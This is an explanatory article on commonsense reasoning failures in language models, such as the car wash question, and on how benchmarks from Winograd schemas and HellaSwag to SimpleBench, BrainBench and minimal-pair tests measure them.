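# Commonsense reasoning failures in deployed language models and how they are tested before release

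## What common sense means and what counts as a failure

Language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model fails at commonsense reasoning when its answer doesn't account for something most adults would consider unprompted. The best-known example began as a post on the social network Mastodon, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026). In it, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

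Nobody in the example mentions that the car must make the trip. This is an unstated prerequisite, and unless it is met the owner cannot reach the goal, however sensible the rest of the advice is. The short distance is a salient cue, a stated detail that biases the answer towards a choice that is usually right but is wrong here. Researchers look for such mistakes using fixed question sets, repeated trials and records of real use, and developers look for them before releasing a model.

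### How a chat assistant produces an answer

Developers build a chat assistant in two main stages. First they train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so they train it further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between answers. For each comparison, raters pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers like it more probable. Training on these comparisons is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

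Next-token prediction and training on human ratings can each contribute to a failure. Song, Han and Goodman (2026) report in their survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, that next-token prediction favours statistically common continuations over deliberate reasoning. In ordinary text, for example, short distances are associated with walking. Human raters also have biases, and training on their choices can strengthen those biases in the model.

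When a user sends a question, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Suppose that at the decisive point "drive" has a probability of 0.7 and "walk" 0.3. Then about three in ten users who send the same question to the same model get the wrong advice. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance matters. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 they become roughly 0.84 and 0.16, and as T approaches zero the probability of "drive" approaches one. Jo tested at a temperature of 0.7 because at zero the trials of one prompt would tend to come out all correct or all wrong, which hides cases where a model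 is right only some of the time. Testers who put the car wash question to 53 models asked it more than once to detect such cases.

Many assistants have a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are ordinary tokens, and every later token depends on them. Jo describes the same effect with a prompt that made the model state its task first. If the statement reads "Get your car to the car wash", driving is the natural answer, but if it focuses on the person, walking becomes plausible again. Written steps can make an unstated condition explicit, so that it affects later text. They can also lock in an early mistake.

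### Definitions since 1958

In *Programs with Common Sense* (1958), the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows.

McCarthy's worked example also involves a car. A man is sitting at his desk at home, his car is at home too, and he wants to get to the airport, so he should walk to the car and drive it there. McCarthy wrote out sixteen premises. Some are facts about location, such as at(I, desk) and at(car, home). One is the rule that a person can drive from one place to another only if the car is at the starting place and the person is at the car. McCarthy expected the program to have everything except the goal and the man's present position in memory already, as general knowledge that no user would bother to supply.

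The car wash question is tricky because walking and driving both achieve at(I, car wash), but the goal is at(car, car wash), which only driving achieves.

In *Getting to the Airport*, Lifschitz, McCain and colleagues call McCarthy's example the oldest planning problem in AI. When McCarthy presented it, Bar-Hillel asked how a machine with countless millions of stored facts would pick out the few that mattered (*Discussion of the Paper*). He also objected that a taxi might be cheaper and that the example ignored time. McCarthy replied that the example was meant for thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem for the program to solve. That is a fair answer to the taxi objection, but the question about relevance is harder. It is also the one that applies to the car wash example, where the needed fact is familiar to everyone but isn't stated.

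In *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence*, Davis and Marcus (2015) illustrate common sense with questions such as whether Prince William is taller than his baby son, whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether sticking a pin into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. Answering such questions takes knowledge of space, time, physical processes, plans and goals, and social interactions. Davis and Marcus hold that common sense almost always involves plausible reasoning, which reaches conclusions that are reasonable given the available information but not certain, whereas McCarthy had relied on deduction. They also describe a "long tail" in which a few situations come up constantly and a vast number hardly ever do, so any list of test questions covers the rare ones thinly.

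Commonsense reasoning, then, is drawing the everyday conclusions about objects, time, people and purposes that most adults draw without special training.

### How far people agree

In *A framework for quantifying individual and collective common sense* (2024), Mark Whiting and Duncan Watts of the University of Pennsylvania took up the empirical question of whether most adults do draw the same conclusions. *How “Common” is Common Sense?*, from their laboratory, CSSLab, explains that they were motivated by a circular definition. People usually define common sense as what all sensible people know, and then recognise sensible people by their common sense.

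According to CSSLab's *Commonsensicality*, the study used 4,407 claims and 2,046 people. Each person rated 50 randomly drawn claims, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. Liu (2024) lists the seven sources of the claims, with their sizes, in *Whiting and Watts (2024)*, a set of slides on the paper. The sources include sentences that volunteers wrote or completed, two collections of everyday knowledge for AI research, news articles, political campaign emails and popular aphorisms.

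Whiting and Watts scored every claim on two measures, consensus and awareness. If a share p of raters agree with a claim, its consensus is 2|p − ½|, which runs from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity in either direction. Its awareness is the share of raters who correctly predict the majority view. The overall score is the square root of the product of the two. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2026) uses the claim that experience is imperative to run a country as an example. Of 22 raters, 19 agreed, for a consensus of 73%, and 21 expected others to agree, for an awareness of 95%, which gives an overall score of 83%. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 12 of 21 people agreed, for a consensus of only 14%.

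Plain factual statements about the physical world scored highest. According to Penn Today, the university's news service, age, education and political leaning made little difference to how closely a person matched the majority, but skill at reading other people's thoughts mattered. Liu reports that only about 8% of people gave matching responses on a quarter of the claims, and almost nobody did on half of them. Whiting and Watts calculated these figures from 50 selected claims, using a statistical model to fill in missing responses because nobody had rated all 50. They think the true figures are even lower.

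The 8% makes disagreement look greater than it is, because a single deviation puts a person outside the group. If answers were independent, about 80% agreement on each of a dozen claims would produce the same number.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that an answer key records what its designer finds obvious, and they cite audits in which fresh raters contradicted up to a quarter of the keyed answers. When they split their human raters at random into two halves, the two sets of scores for the claims correlated at only 0.60. Some of that disagreement must be noise, because each half had only about a dozen raters for a typical claim. The finding is still evidence against the assumption that every commonsense question has one right answer, though its strength depends on the question. Whiting and Watts asked people to accept or reject general statements, many of them sayings and slogans, and never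 asked for a plan. People agree most about plain physical facts, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed, and a single key is defensible for these. For questions about manners, motives or proverbs, a designer should first check the key against a sample of people.

### Mistakes of other sorts

A model that gives the wrong year for a battle has made a factual error that everyday inference could not have prevented. Other errors are harder to classify. In a case from *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), someone sets out to fuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. If the model compares pump prices, it may have wrong information about the car, which is a factual error, or it may have failed to use correct information, which is a reasoning failure. The advice looks the same in both cases, so a tester has to ask separately what powers the car.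 If the model correctly answers that the same car is electric, the fault is in its reasoning.

It can also be hard to separate failures of common sense from failures to follow instructions. An assistant that writes a page when asked for one sentence has misread the request. If a host asks for a vegetarian menu and the assistant suggests mushroom risotto made with chicken stock, the menu contains no pieces of meat, but the assistant has missed that chicken stock isn't vegetarian. Most people would call that a lapse of common sense, though a strict grader would also count it as a failure to follow instructions.

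If five shirts dry on a line in four hours, ten shirts also dry in four hours. A model that answers "eight" has multiplied correctly, but it should not have multiplied at all. Errors with clock times are harder to classify. If a train leaves at 23:40 on Friday and the journey takes fifty minutes, a model might put the arrival at 00:30 on Friday. The model may have lost a carry in the sum or failed to apply the fact that midnight starts a new day, and it is impossible to tell which from the answer alone.

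Eight hours is right if the line holds only five shirts. The question does not specify the line's capacity, and a grader should not count a reasonable reading as a failure. Defenders of the answer "walk" can likewise suggest that the car is already at the car wash. That reading is possible but strained, since an owner whose car is already there would hardly ask whether to drive. Wu and colleagues try to prevent such defences by requiring each question to contain something impossible by common knowledge and to offer no side task that a model could complete while ignoring the impossibility.

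### Kinds of error

The failures that remain after these exclusions vary a good deal. The car wash answer misses an unstated physical prerequisite, and so does any plan to carry water with a slotted spoon, an example from Wu and colleagues. Dividing the volume of a bucket by the volume of the spoon gives a number of trips, but the water would drain through the holes in the spoon.

Other answers take the wrong viewpoint, giving what is true or what the text reveals when the question was about what a particular person could see or believe. Psychologists test children for this with a container whose label does not match its contents. A visitor who has never opened a biscuit tin that holds sewing thread will expect biscuits, so "thread" is the wrong answer to a question about what the visitor thinks is inside.

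A model makes an error of time order when it puts an effect before its cause. Wu and colleagues give the example of a question about buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain, which a failing model might answer with the number of umbrellas to buy. A system makes an error of social or conversational intent when it follows the words of a request but defeats its purpose. Davis and Marcus imagine a robot waiter that fetches a guest a glass of wine, finds a dead cockroach in it and pours anyway.

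A question with a false premise assumes something untrue. One of Wu and colleagues' categories covers look-alikes that no institution accepts, such as a photograph of banknotes in place of money. If a customer asks how many photographs of a twenty-pound note will settle a sixty-pound bill, the answer "three" is correct arithmetic but relies on the false premise that photographs of money can pay a bill.

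The last kind of failure is the stereotyped default, in which a model applies the typical case despite a stated exception. Defaults are useful when they can be dropped. In the scheme that Davis and Marcus describe, a program may assume that a bird can fly, but drops the assumption for penguins. In an old riddle, a surgeon refuses to operate on a boy because he is "my son", although the boy's father is dead. The solution is that the surgeon is his mother. If the riddle is changed to say that the surgeon is the boy's father, "his mother" is still the answer to the familiar version but is now wrong.

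One question can belong to several kinds. The umbrella plan reverses time, but it also rests on the false premise that umbrellas prevent rain.

Song and colleagues classify a wider field by type of reasoning and type of failure. Embodied reasoning depends on physical interaction with the world, while non-embodied reasoning is either informal (intuitive judgement, social life) or formal (logic, mathematics, code). Fundamental failures come from a model's architecture or training and affect many tasks, application-specific limitations belong to a particular domain, and robustness issues appear when a small change of wording changes the result. Their broad definition of a failure includes answers that depart from "factual correctness", so giving the wrong date for a battle would count.

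The survey's categories overlap, and it acknowledges some of the overlap. It files text-only questions about physical common sense under embodied reasoning, although answering them involves no physical interaction. It classes cognitive biases as fundamental and trouble reasoning about other people's beliefs as a domain limitation, but says both also lead to robustness problems. The car wash question would fit in at least two places, as text-based physical common sense and as a bias towards distracting detail. The scheme works better for indexing the literature than for classifying individual errors. The label "fundamental" also has to be read in light of its date, because the models that Song and colleagues treat as state of the art in physical reasoning are OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, from 2024 and early 2025.

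### Benchmarks, human baselines and model judges

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key and a scoring rule, which lets anyone compare models on the same questions. Two benchmarks for common sense are BrainBench and SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 questions that Wu and colleagues built. The meaning of a score depends on how the designers chose the questions. Wu and colleagues used a strong model's wrong answers to select and rewrite the SaliTrap questions, and they state that the set exposes weaknesses but does not estimate how often these occur in everyday use.

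A human baseline is the score of a sample of people on the same questions. Published baselines usually give a single figure, which Nguyen and colleagues reject because people differ so much. They ranked each of 35 models against 2,046 human raters, comparing it with each person only on the 50 statements that person had rated. Twenty-five models fell below the median person. The best, Mixtral-8x22B from the French company Mistral AI, scored higher than 64.5% of people. Most of the 35, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024 or earlier, and none is from 2026. Models also score higher for agreeing with the majority, whatever the majority believes, so Claude 3 Opus lost credit for rejecting the saying about success and showing up.

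Written answers of several paragraphs are harder to grade than a choice between options A and B. Jo's first scoring program searched the answers for "walk" and "drive", but it was useless because it classed every answer that discussed both as ambiguous. The second looked for 23 patterns of recommendation, but Jo still had to remove the asterisks that mark bold type before the patterns would match.

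Many researchers instead use a model judge, a second language model that grades each answer. The judge in Wu and colleagues' study chooses among five labels: the answer carries out the impossible task without comment, raises the problem only after working through the numbers, recognises the problem but complies anyway, declines without showing any understanding, or identifies the problem and declines with a sound explanation. Only the last counts as a pass. A keyword search could not tell these apart. But the judge is also a language model, so it can miss the same prerequisite as the model it is grading. Testers can reduce that risk by giving the judge the correct explanation along with the answer, and they can estimate how often it still errs by having people grade a sample of the same answers.

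## Fixed question sets, from Winograd schemas to SimpleBench

Almost every commonsense benchmark has a fixed set of answer options, which makes grading easy. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) counted 104 text benchmarks for common sense and found only one that accepted free-form answers to questions.

### Winograd schemas

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 as a replacement for the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The idea came from a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. Levesque's standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large." The program has to decide whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "small" replaces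 "large." Readers make the switch without noticing, presumably because they know that a thing may not fit if it is too big or its container is too small.

Levesque excluded pairs that simple word matching would solve. If some women stop taking pills because "they were pregnant", "they" must refer to the women, since "pregnant" can't describe pills. He also excluded a sentence in which a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together.

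The designers planned to use one sentence from each pair, picked at random, which seemed to rule out shortcuts. A program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun, for example, would be right about one sentence of each pair and wrong about the other, so it would average 50%, no better than guessing. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that changes. To do better, a program has to use "large" or "small", and the designers assumed that this would require knowledge of objects and containers.

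But a program can also resolve the pronoun from statistical associations with the changing word. In one schema, a tree falls through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. People often write about repairing roofs and seldom about repairing trees, so a program can choose correctly from those associations alone. Kocijan and colleagues report that Trichelair and others found 37 such sentences among the 273 in the standard set, or 13.6%. Levesque's conditions excluded them, but nobody had a reliable way to check. Good schemas were also slow to write, and Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour.

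Six programs entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best scored 58% on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun questions. Researchers then turned to language models. One method replaces the pronoun with each candidate and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the resulting sentences. In May 2019 a system built on BERT, a language model from Google, reached 72.5% on the 273 sentences. By November another system, fine-tuned (trained further) on thousands of similar questions, had reached 90.1%. GPT-3 scored 88.3% in 2020 without such fine-tuning. Groups of people have scored between 86.5% and about 96% on the various collections of these sentences.

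Contamination (the presence of test questions in a model's training data) can't fully explain the high scores, though it is an obvious suspicion because the schemas had been on the web for years. In June 2019, a system scored 89.0% on WNLI, a version of the test whose 145 test questions came from a previously unreleased collection.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's original designers, concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to grade but did not adequately test commonsense reasoning. They thought the mistake was assuming that a machine must use everyday knowledge to resolve a pronoun because people do. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this in February 2011, predicting that "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" would beat the challenge without any understanding. *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* (2018) also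 examined whether high scores on such tests show that a system has common sense.

Two experiments support this doubt. When Elazar and others tightened the scoring and the training conditions, the scores of existing models fell significantly. In the other experiment, models that picked the right referent often could not pick the right explanation for it. Both experiments tested models from 2022 or earlier, and Elazar's group studied only models with task-specific training. The history shows that a high score was weak evidence of common sense, but not how much common sense those models had.

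### Adversarial filtering and HellaSwag

Since experts could write only a few hundred schemas, other researchers tried to generate hard questions automatically. The 2018 SWAG benchmark gave a model the caption of a moment in a video and four candidates for what happened next, one of which was the real next caption. People scored 88% and the best model at first scored under 60%, but BERT soon passed 86%.

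In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined how BERT answered SWAG questions. When they trained and tested the model without the context, so that it saw only the four endings, its accuracy fell from 86.7% to 74.8%. Shuffling the words inside each ending, with the context in place, lowered accuracy by less than ten points. With no context and shuffled words, BERT still scored 60.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. A language model had written the wrong endings, and BERT had evidently learned to recognise that model's style.

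Their new benchmark, HellaSwag, used the same method as SWAG, adversarial filtering, but with stronger models:

1. The researchers collected contexts with their real continuations, from video captions and from the how-to site WikiHow.
2. A language model, OpenAI's original GPT, wrote many false endings for each context.
3. A program split the questions at random into two parts and trained a classifier, BERT-Large, on one part to tell real endings from generated ones.
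4. The program ran the classifier on the other part and replaced the false endings that it spotted easily with new ones from the supply.
5. It then made a new random split, trained a fresh classifier and repeated the exchange until the classifier's accuracy stopped falling.
6. People read what was left, and the researchers replaced any false ending that struck readers as realistic.

The surviving false endings are fluent and on topic but wrong, such as advice that drivers stop at a red light for no more than two seconds.

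The method depends heavily on the model that writes the endings. With SWAG's old generator, the classifier's accuracy never fell below about 75%, no matter how many rounds the program ran. With GPT, it fell below 30% on the video captions. Longer endings gave the generator more room for mistakes, which helped both people and the classifier, so the researchers settled on two sentences for the WikiHow questions.

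HellaSwag has 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6%, and the best model, BERT-Large, scored 47.3%. The human figure is probably higher than one person would score, because it comes from a majority vote of five people on each question. BERT-Large's score was low partly by design, since the researchers had removed whatever was easy for BERT-Large. But models that were not used in the filtering did no better, including one that scored 59% on SWAG and only 33.3% on HellaSwag.

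Filtering makes a test hard for the classifiers available at the time, and Zellers and colleagues argued that benchmarks would have to change as models did. HellaSwag did not change, and by 2025 Qwen-2.5 32B, a mid-sized open model from Alibaba, scored 92% on it.

### CommonsenseQA, PIQA and WinoGrande

According to *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a comparison of human and model reasoning, CommonsenseQA has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions on everyday knowledge, and PIQA has about 21,000 on everyday actions and the shape, material and use of objects. Each PIQA question gives a goal and two proposed methods, only one of which works. For example, one question asks for the better way to cut a piece of glass.

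WinoGrande was an attempt to fix the Winograd challenge by making it much larger. Crowd workers wrote about 44,000 pronoun problems, and other workers checked them. A filter then trained many simple classifiers on random subsets of the problems and discarded those that more than three quarters of the classifiers solved, which left 12,282.

The filter often removed only one sentence of a pair. Kocijan and colleagues found that 56% of the remaining problems were missing their other half, so they no longer guarded against rules that ignore the changing word. Some can also be solved by word association. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the question is which of them had terrible nerves. The best system scored 79.1% when the test came out and just over 91% by 2021, against 94% for people.

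All these tests are now saturated, meaning the best models score too high for the results to distinguish between them. SWAG was saturated within months, the Winograd schemas in 2019, and WinoGrande in 2021. For most of the others, *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) cites OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence that the best models had come close to human scores. Developers still use the old tests. For example, the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 include PIQA scores.

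### Whether the scores measure common sense

HellaSwag remains popular partly because it suits small models that follow instructions badly. Such a model doesn't have to write an answer. The testing program attaches each ending to the context in turn and computes the average log-probability of the n tokens in the resulting text:

L = (1/n) × Σ log P(token | all earlier tokens)

The ending with the highest L counts as the model's choice. For example, a two-token text with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 has an L of −1.15, using natural logarithms. It loses to a two-token text with probabilities 0.4 and 0.4, which has an L of −0.92.

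This calculation also works without the context. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) used this to check the benchmark's construct validity, meaning whether it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. They ran ten models on the 10,042 questions in HellaSwag's public validation set, first normally and then with the context removed. On average, 68% of the models' choices stayed the same. Results were similar when the placeholder text "Lorem ipsum dolor" replaced the context. Without the context, all ten models chose the right ending on 18% of the questions, and at least five did so on half.

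A model may read the context and still choose the ending it would have chosen without it, so the context is not necessarily useless for 68% of the questions. The published breakdown gives a better idea of the effect. When the testers compared probabilities, Qwen-2.5 32B was right on 84% of the questions with the context and 62% without it, so the context added 22 points. But 62% is still 37 points above guessing, and none of those 37 points can come from reasoning about the situation, because the model never saw it.

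Chizhov and colleagues argue that contamination is not the main cause, because memorised answers would be right and many of the choices that stayed the same were wrong. This argument holds for small models such as the one-billion-parameter Pythia, which repeated a wrong choice on 39% of the questions and a right one on 32%. Qwen-2.5 32B repeated a wrong choice on 12% and a right one on 60%, so memorisation remains a possible explanation for the larger models.

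To find faults in the questions, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet label the whole validation set. It marked the context as ungrammatical in 39.7% of questions, found at least one other option as good as the keyed answer in 21.1%, disagreed with the key in 3.7% and found every option implausible in 4.1%. The prompts included the keyed answer, which may have biased Claude toward agreeing with it. Chizhov and colleagues attribute the ungrammatical contexts to GPT, but Zellers and colleagues report that GPT wrote only the false endings. Claude marked 95.7% of the video-caption contexts as ungrammatical, compared with 12.9% of those from WikiHow.

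*HellaSwag or HellaBad*, an earlier blog post by Surge AI, a company that sells training data, reported similar faults. Reviewers found errors in 36% of a sample of 300 HellaSwag questions. In one question, a man lifts weights in a "roofed gym", and the continuation marked correct is that a woman "is lifting eights while he man sits to watch her".

A model can match the answer key even when the question makes no sense. When Qwen-2.5 32B was given all four options at once and gave the number of its choice, it agreed with the key on 83% of the questions for which Claude had found no good answer. Either it picked the least bad option or it had been trained on the answers. The length of the endings is another clue to the answer. Llama 3.2 1B was right 72% of the time when the correct ending was the longest and 59% when a wrong ending was.

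The researchers then removed the questions with these faults, along with those that at least seven of the ten models could answer without the context. They published the remaining 1,525 questions, about 15% of the set, as GoldenSwag. The small models now score below chance without the context, partly because the researchers used those models' answers to select the questions. The cleaned test is fairer, but the larger models score higher on it than on the original.

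HellaSwag's makers kept the answers to its official test set private to guard against contamination, but many developers use the public validation set instead. Researchers can also look for memorised answers by changing the questions. *HellaSwag-Pro*, by Li, Li and colleagues, does this with 11,200 cases covering seven types of variant in two languages, and reports that some variations lead models to wrong answers.

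HellaSwag is not unusual in having faulty questions. Davis surveyed more than a hundred text benchmarks for common sense in 2023 and, according to Chizhov and colleagues, found that such questions are common.

### SimpleBench

SimpleBench dates from 2024, when models had caught up with people on most of the older tests. Its questions cover space and time, social situations and tricks of wording, and are meant to be easy for anyone with a high-school education. There are 213 questions, each with six options, according to the *SimpleBench* page of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A model's score is its average over five runs of the whole set, usually at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt tells the model to think step by step and says that it always picks "the most realistic answer", a useful hint that a person asking for everyday advice would not normally give.

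SimpleBench's makers had tested 13 models when they released it, and OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. On an older copy of the leaderboard, GPT-4o scored 17.8%, about what guessing would give. GPT-4o mini scored 10.7%, which means it chose wrong answers more often than random guessing would have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro later reached 62.4% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview 76.4%.

The human baseline on SimpleBench is 83.7%, and models passed it in 2026. The makers used to state on the project's page that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, but they have since struck out that statement and the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), a browser company's page, reproduces the leaderboard of 8 September 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 86.6%, followed by GPT-6 Astra Pro with 86.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.6%, just below the human baseline,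 and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 82.4%.

The human baseline of 83.7% comes from nine people who each answered 25 random questions, for a total of 225 answers. Even if all nine were equally good at such questions, chance alone would put a margin of about five points on either side of the baseline. All the scores on that September list fall within this margin. The best models now do about as well on SimpleBench as this small group did, but a three-point lead is too small to show that they do better than people in general. The 45-point rise since o1-preview is much larger than any such margin.

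### BrainBench

Tang's BrainBench, which appeared in March 2026, has 100 questions, five in each of 20 categories of mistake. In one question, the user has to return a rental car to an agency across the street and asks whether to walk or drive. Tang collected the categories from earlier studies, online compilations of AI failures and private experiments. The set covers mistakes that models were already known to make, so a score on it does not estimate how often they go wrong in ordinary use.

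Tang sent each question to eight models without any instructions or examples, and a model judge compared the free-form answers with the key. The paper reports ten runs per question, but its results table lists 300 answers per model, or three runs of 100 questions. The category scores also suggest three runs, because they are all multiples of one fifteenth, as they would be for five questions asked three times each.

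| Model | Accuracy, English | Right in every run, English | Accuracy, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning mode | 80.3% | 74.0% | 80.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 69.0% | 73.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning mode | 74.0% | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 63.0% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.7% | 27.0% | 37.0% |
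| GPT-4o Mini | 39.7% | 24.0% | 32.3% |

The models scored lowest on two categories, averaging 40% on each. One contains questions like the car wash, where an object has to be brought along. The other concerns viewpoint, as when someone leans out of a bedroom window to inspect the roof above it. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini lowered the car wash average by getting every question of that type wrong in every run. The other six models averaged 53% on them. Guessing between walking and driving would be right half the time, so 40%, which Tang calls "near chance", suggests that something draws the models towards the wrong answer. The models scored highest on exponential growth, averaging 95%. Tang suggests that they have seen the classic examples, such as lily pads that double every day, many times in training.

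The Chinese version tests whether the failures depend on English wording. Average accuracy was 64.0% in Chinese and 66.6% in English, so the failures persist in Chinese. Results for individual models vary more. GPT-5.4 in reasoning mode scored 8.3 points lower in Chinese than in English, while Claude Opus 4.6 without reasoning mode scored 6.0 points higher and had the highest score of any model in either language. Tang guesses that Chinese phrasing disrupts habits learned from English, but no experiment tested this.

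Reasoning mode added 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for Claude Opus 4.6. It helped both models most with questions about what a speaker really wants, where they gained 26.7 and 33.3 points. But GPT-5.4 lost 26.7 points on everyday physics, and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20 on questions that depend on the exact scope of a word. Tang describes this as an "overthinking paradox", in which further reasoning leads a model to abandon a correct first answer. The evidence for this is thin because each category has only 15 answers per model. A drop of 26.7 points is four answers and a drop of 20 is three, so a single question that went wrong in all three runs would account for the second drop. On the car wash type, GPT-5.4 gained two correct answers and Claude Opus 4.6 lost one.

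Tang calls the questions "trivially easy for humans" but acknowledges that there is no formal human baseline. Some of the answers marked correct are debatable. In one question, the user's internet connection is down and they can either google the troubleshooting steps or phone the provider. The answer marked correct is to phone, because googling needs the internet. Yet many people would search on a phone with mobile data, and anyone who can ask an online assistant the question has some kind of connection. Every model got the same three of the 100 questions wrong in every run. Tang takes these to be blind spots that all the models share, but the answers marked correct could equally be wrong. Putting the questions to a few dozen people would show which explanation is right.

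Tang tested models older than those that led SimpleBench in September. BrainBench has no scores for the Fable or GPT-6 models.

### What a single answer key hides

Some answers that are right in one country are doubtful in another. In one Winograd schema, Bob paid for Charlie's college education, but Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the question is who is hurt or ungrateful. Kocijan and colleagues note that this schema might not work so well in a culture where college is nearly free.

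*Global PIQA* (2025) is an attempt to write such questions locally. More than 350 researchers from over 65 countries took part, and for the main set they wrote 100 questions directly in each of 136 language varieties, using PIQA's format of one prompt and two solutions. About 60% of the questions depend on local culture, such as a dish, a holiday, or a law or custom that changes the right answer from region to region. Native speakers checked all the questions, and in a last round contributors still changed 7.3% of them in the original language. Some groups tried having language models draft questions, and the two that reported how many drafts they kept had kept 14.6% and 22.0%.

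A second set of 103 questions, each with four options, avoids local references so that the same questions can be translated into 131 language varieties. Some proprietary models average over 90% across languages on Global PIQA, but on the translated set the best proprietary model scores 68 percentage points lower in its worst language than in its best. Its score in the worst language is therefore at most 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. The best open-weight model scores over 25 points lower on average for the languages of sub-Saharan Africa than for those of Europe or East Asia.

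These gaps are weak evidence about cultural knowledge, because the translated questions were written to require none. If a model can predict in English how a bucket or a ladder behaves, it presumably doesn't lose that knowledge in another language. More likely, it can't parse the question well enough to apply it. The user gets the same bad advice either way, but the remedy would be more training text in that language.

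Global PIQA still has one correct answer per question, though that answer is specific to a particular community. Nguyen and colleagues used no answer key. They ranked models against individual people and also had each model simulate a whole population, then compared how much the simulated people agreed on each statement with how much real people did. The two levels of agreement correlated only modestly.

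In both comparisons, smaller open-weight models did surprisingly well against the large proprietary ones, which lead on SimpleBench. SimpleBench credits the one answer its makers intended, even where the wording suggests a different one to most readers, while Nguyen and colleagues' ranking credits agreement with the majority.

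## Paired questions that differ in one fact

A model that tells someone to drive to the car wash may have taken into account that the car has to be there, or it may favour driving whenever the choice is between walking and driving. A benchmark that contains only the original question, such as BrainBench, gives full marks in both cases.

Changing one fact can distinguish a model that accounts for the need to have the car at the car wash from one that always favours driving. Suppose the customer is going there to buy a gift card instead. The customer doesn't need the car, and the car wash is only 50 metres away, so the sensible advice is to walk. Only the first model changes its answer to "walk". Two versions of a question that differ in one fact, chosen so that the right answer changes, are called a minimal pair. The two sentences of a Winograd schema are an example.

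In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to unstated prerequisites. They tested 17 models in all through a study of how distance affects the answer, a broad set of 500 prompts, and a smaller set of carefully checked pairs called CORE-100.

### Selectivity

Each scenario offers two actions. The cautious action, such as driving, satisfies the prerequisite, and the other, such as walking, is the one that the salient cue suggests. Li and colleagues put both versions of a scenario to a model several times and estimate two probabilities:

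- p_A is the probability that the model chooses the cautious action when the prerequisite applies (A stands for "active").
- p_R is the probability that it chooses the cautious action when an edit has removed the prerequisite.

Selectivity is the difference between them:

S = p_A − p_R

Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on the two versions:

(p_A + (1 − p_R)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

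On CORE-100, Claude Opus 4.6 had a p_A of 1.00 and a p_R of 0.18, so its selectivity was 0.82 and its balanced accuracy 0.91. A model that always answered "drive" would have a p_A and a p_R of 1, giving it a selectivity of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A model that always answered "walk" would have the same selectivity and balanced accuracy. On the original questions, the first model would have an ordinary accuracy of 100% and the second 0%, although neither model's answers depend on the prerequisite.

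A model can miss a prerequisite that applies, with probability 1 − p_A, or apply one that doesn't, with probability p_R. If it makes the second error more often than the first, its ordinary accuracy exceeds its balanced accuracy by half the difference between the two error rates. For Claude Opus 4.6, that is (0.18 − 0) / 2, or 0.09.

Selectivity gives both errors the same weight, even when one is worse. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to have the car washed defeats the purpose of the trip. In other cases over-caution is the worse error, as when an assistant sends someone who needs an ordinary photocopy to an expensive office that certifies documents.

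### How distance affects the answer

For the distance study, Li and colleagues used seven models whose weights are public, because they could read the exact probabilities of the possible answers. Five were Qwen models from Alibaba and two were GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. After each question the researchers added "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the next word:

s = log p(WALK) − log p(DRIVE)

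A positive score favours walking and a negative score favours driving. At +2.2, for example, walking is about nine times as probable as driving.

The researchers set the car wash at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a coffee shop, where the customer doesn't need to bring anything. A model that treated the need to bring the car as decisive would favour driving to the car wash at every distance.

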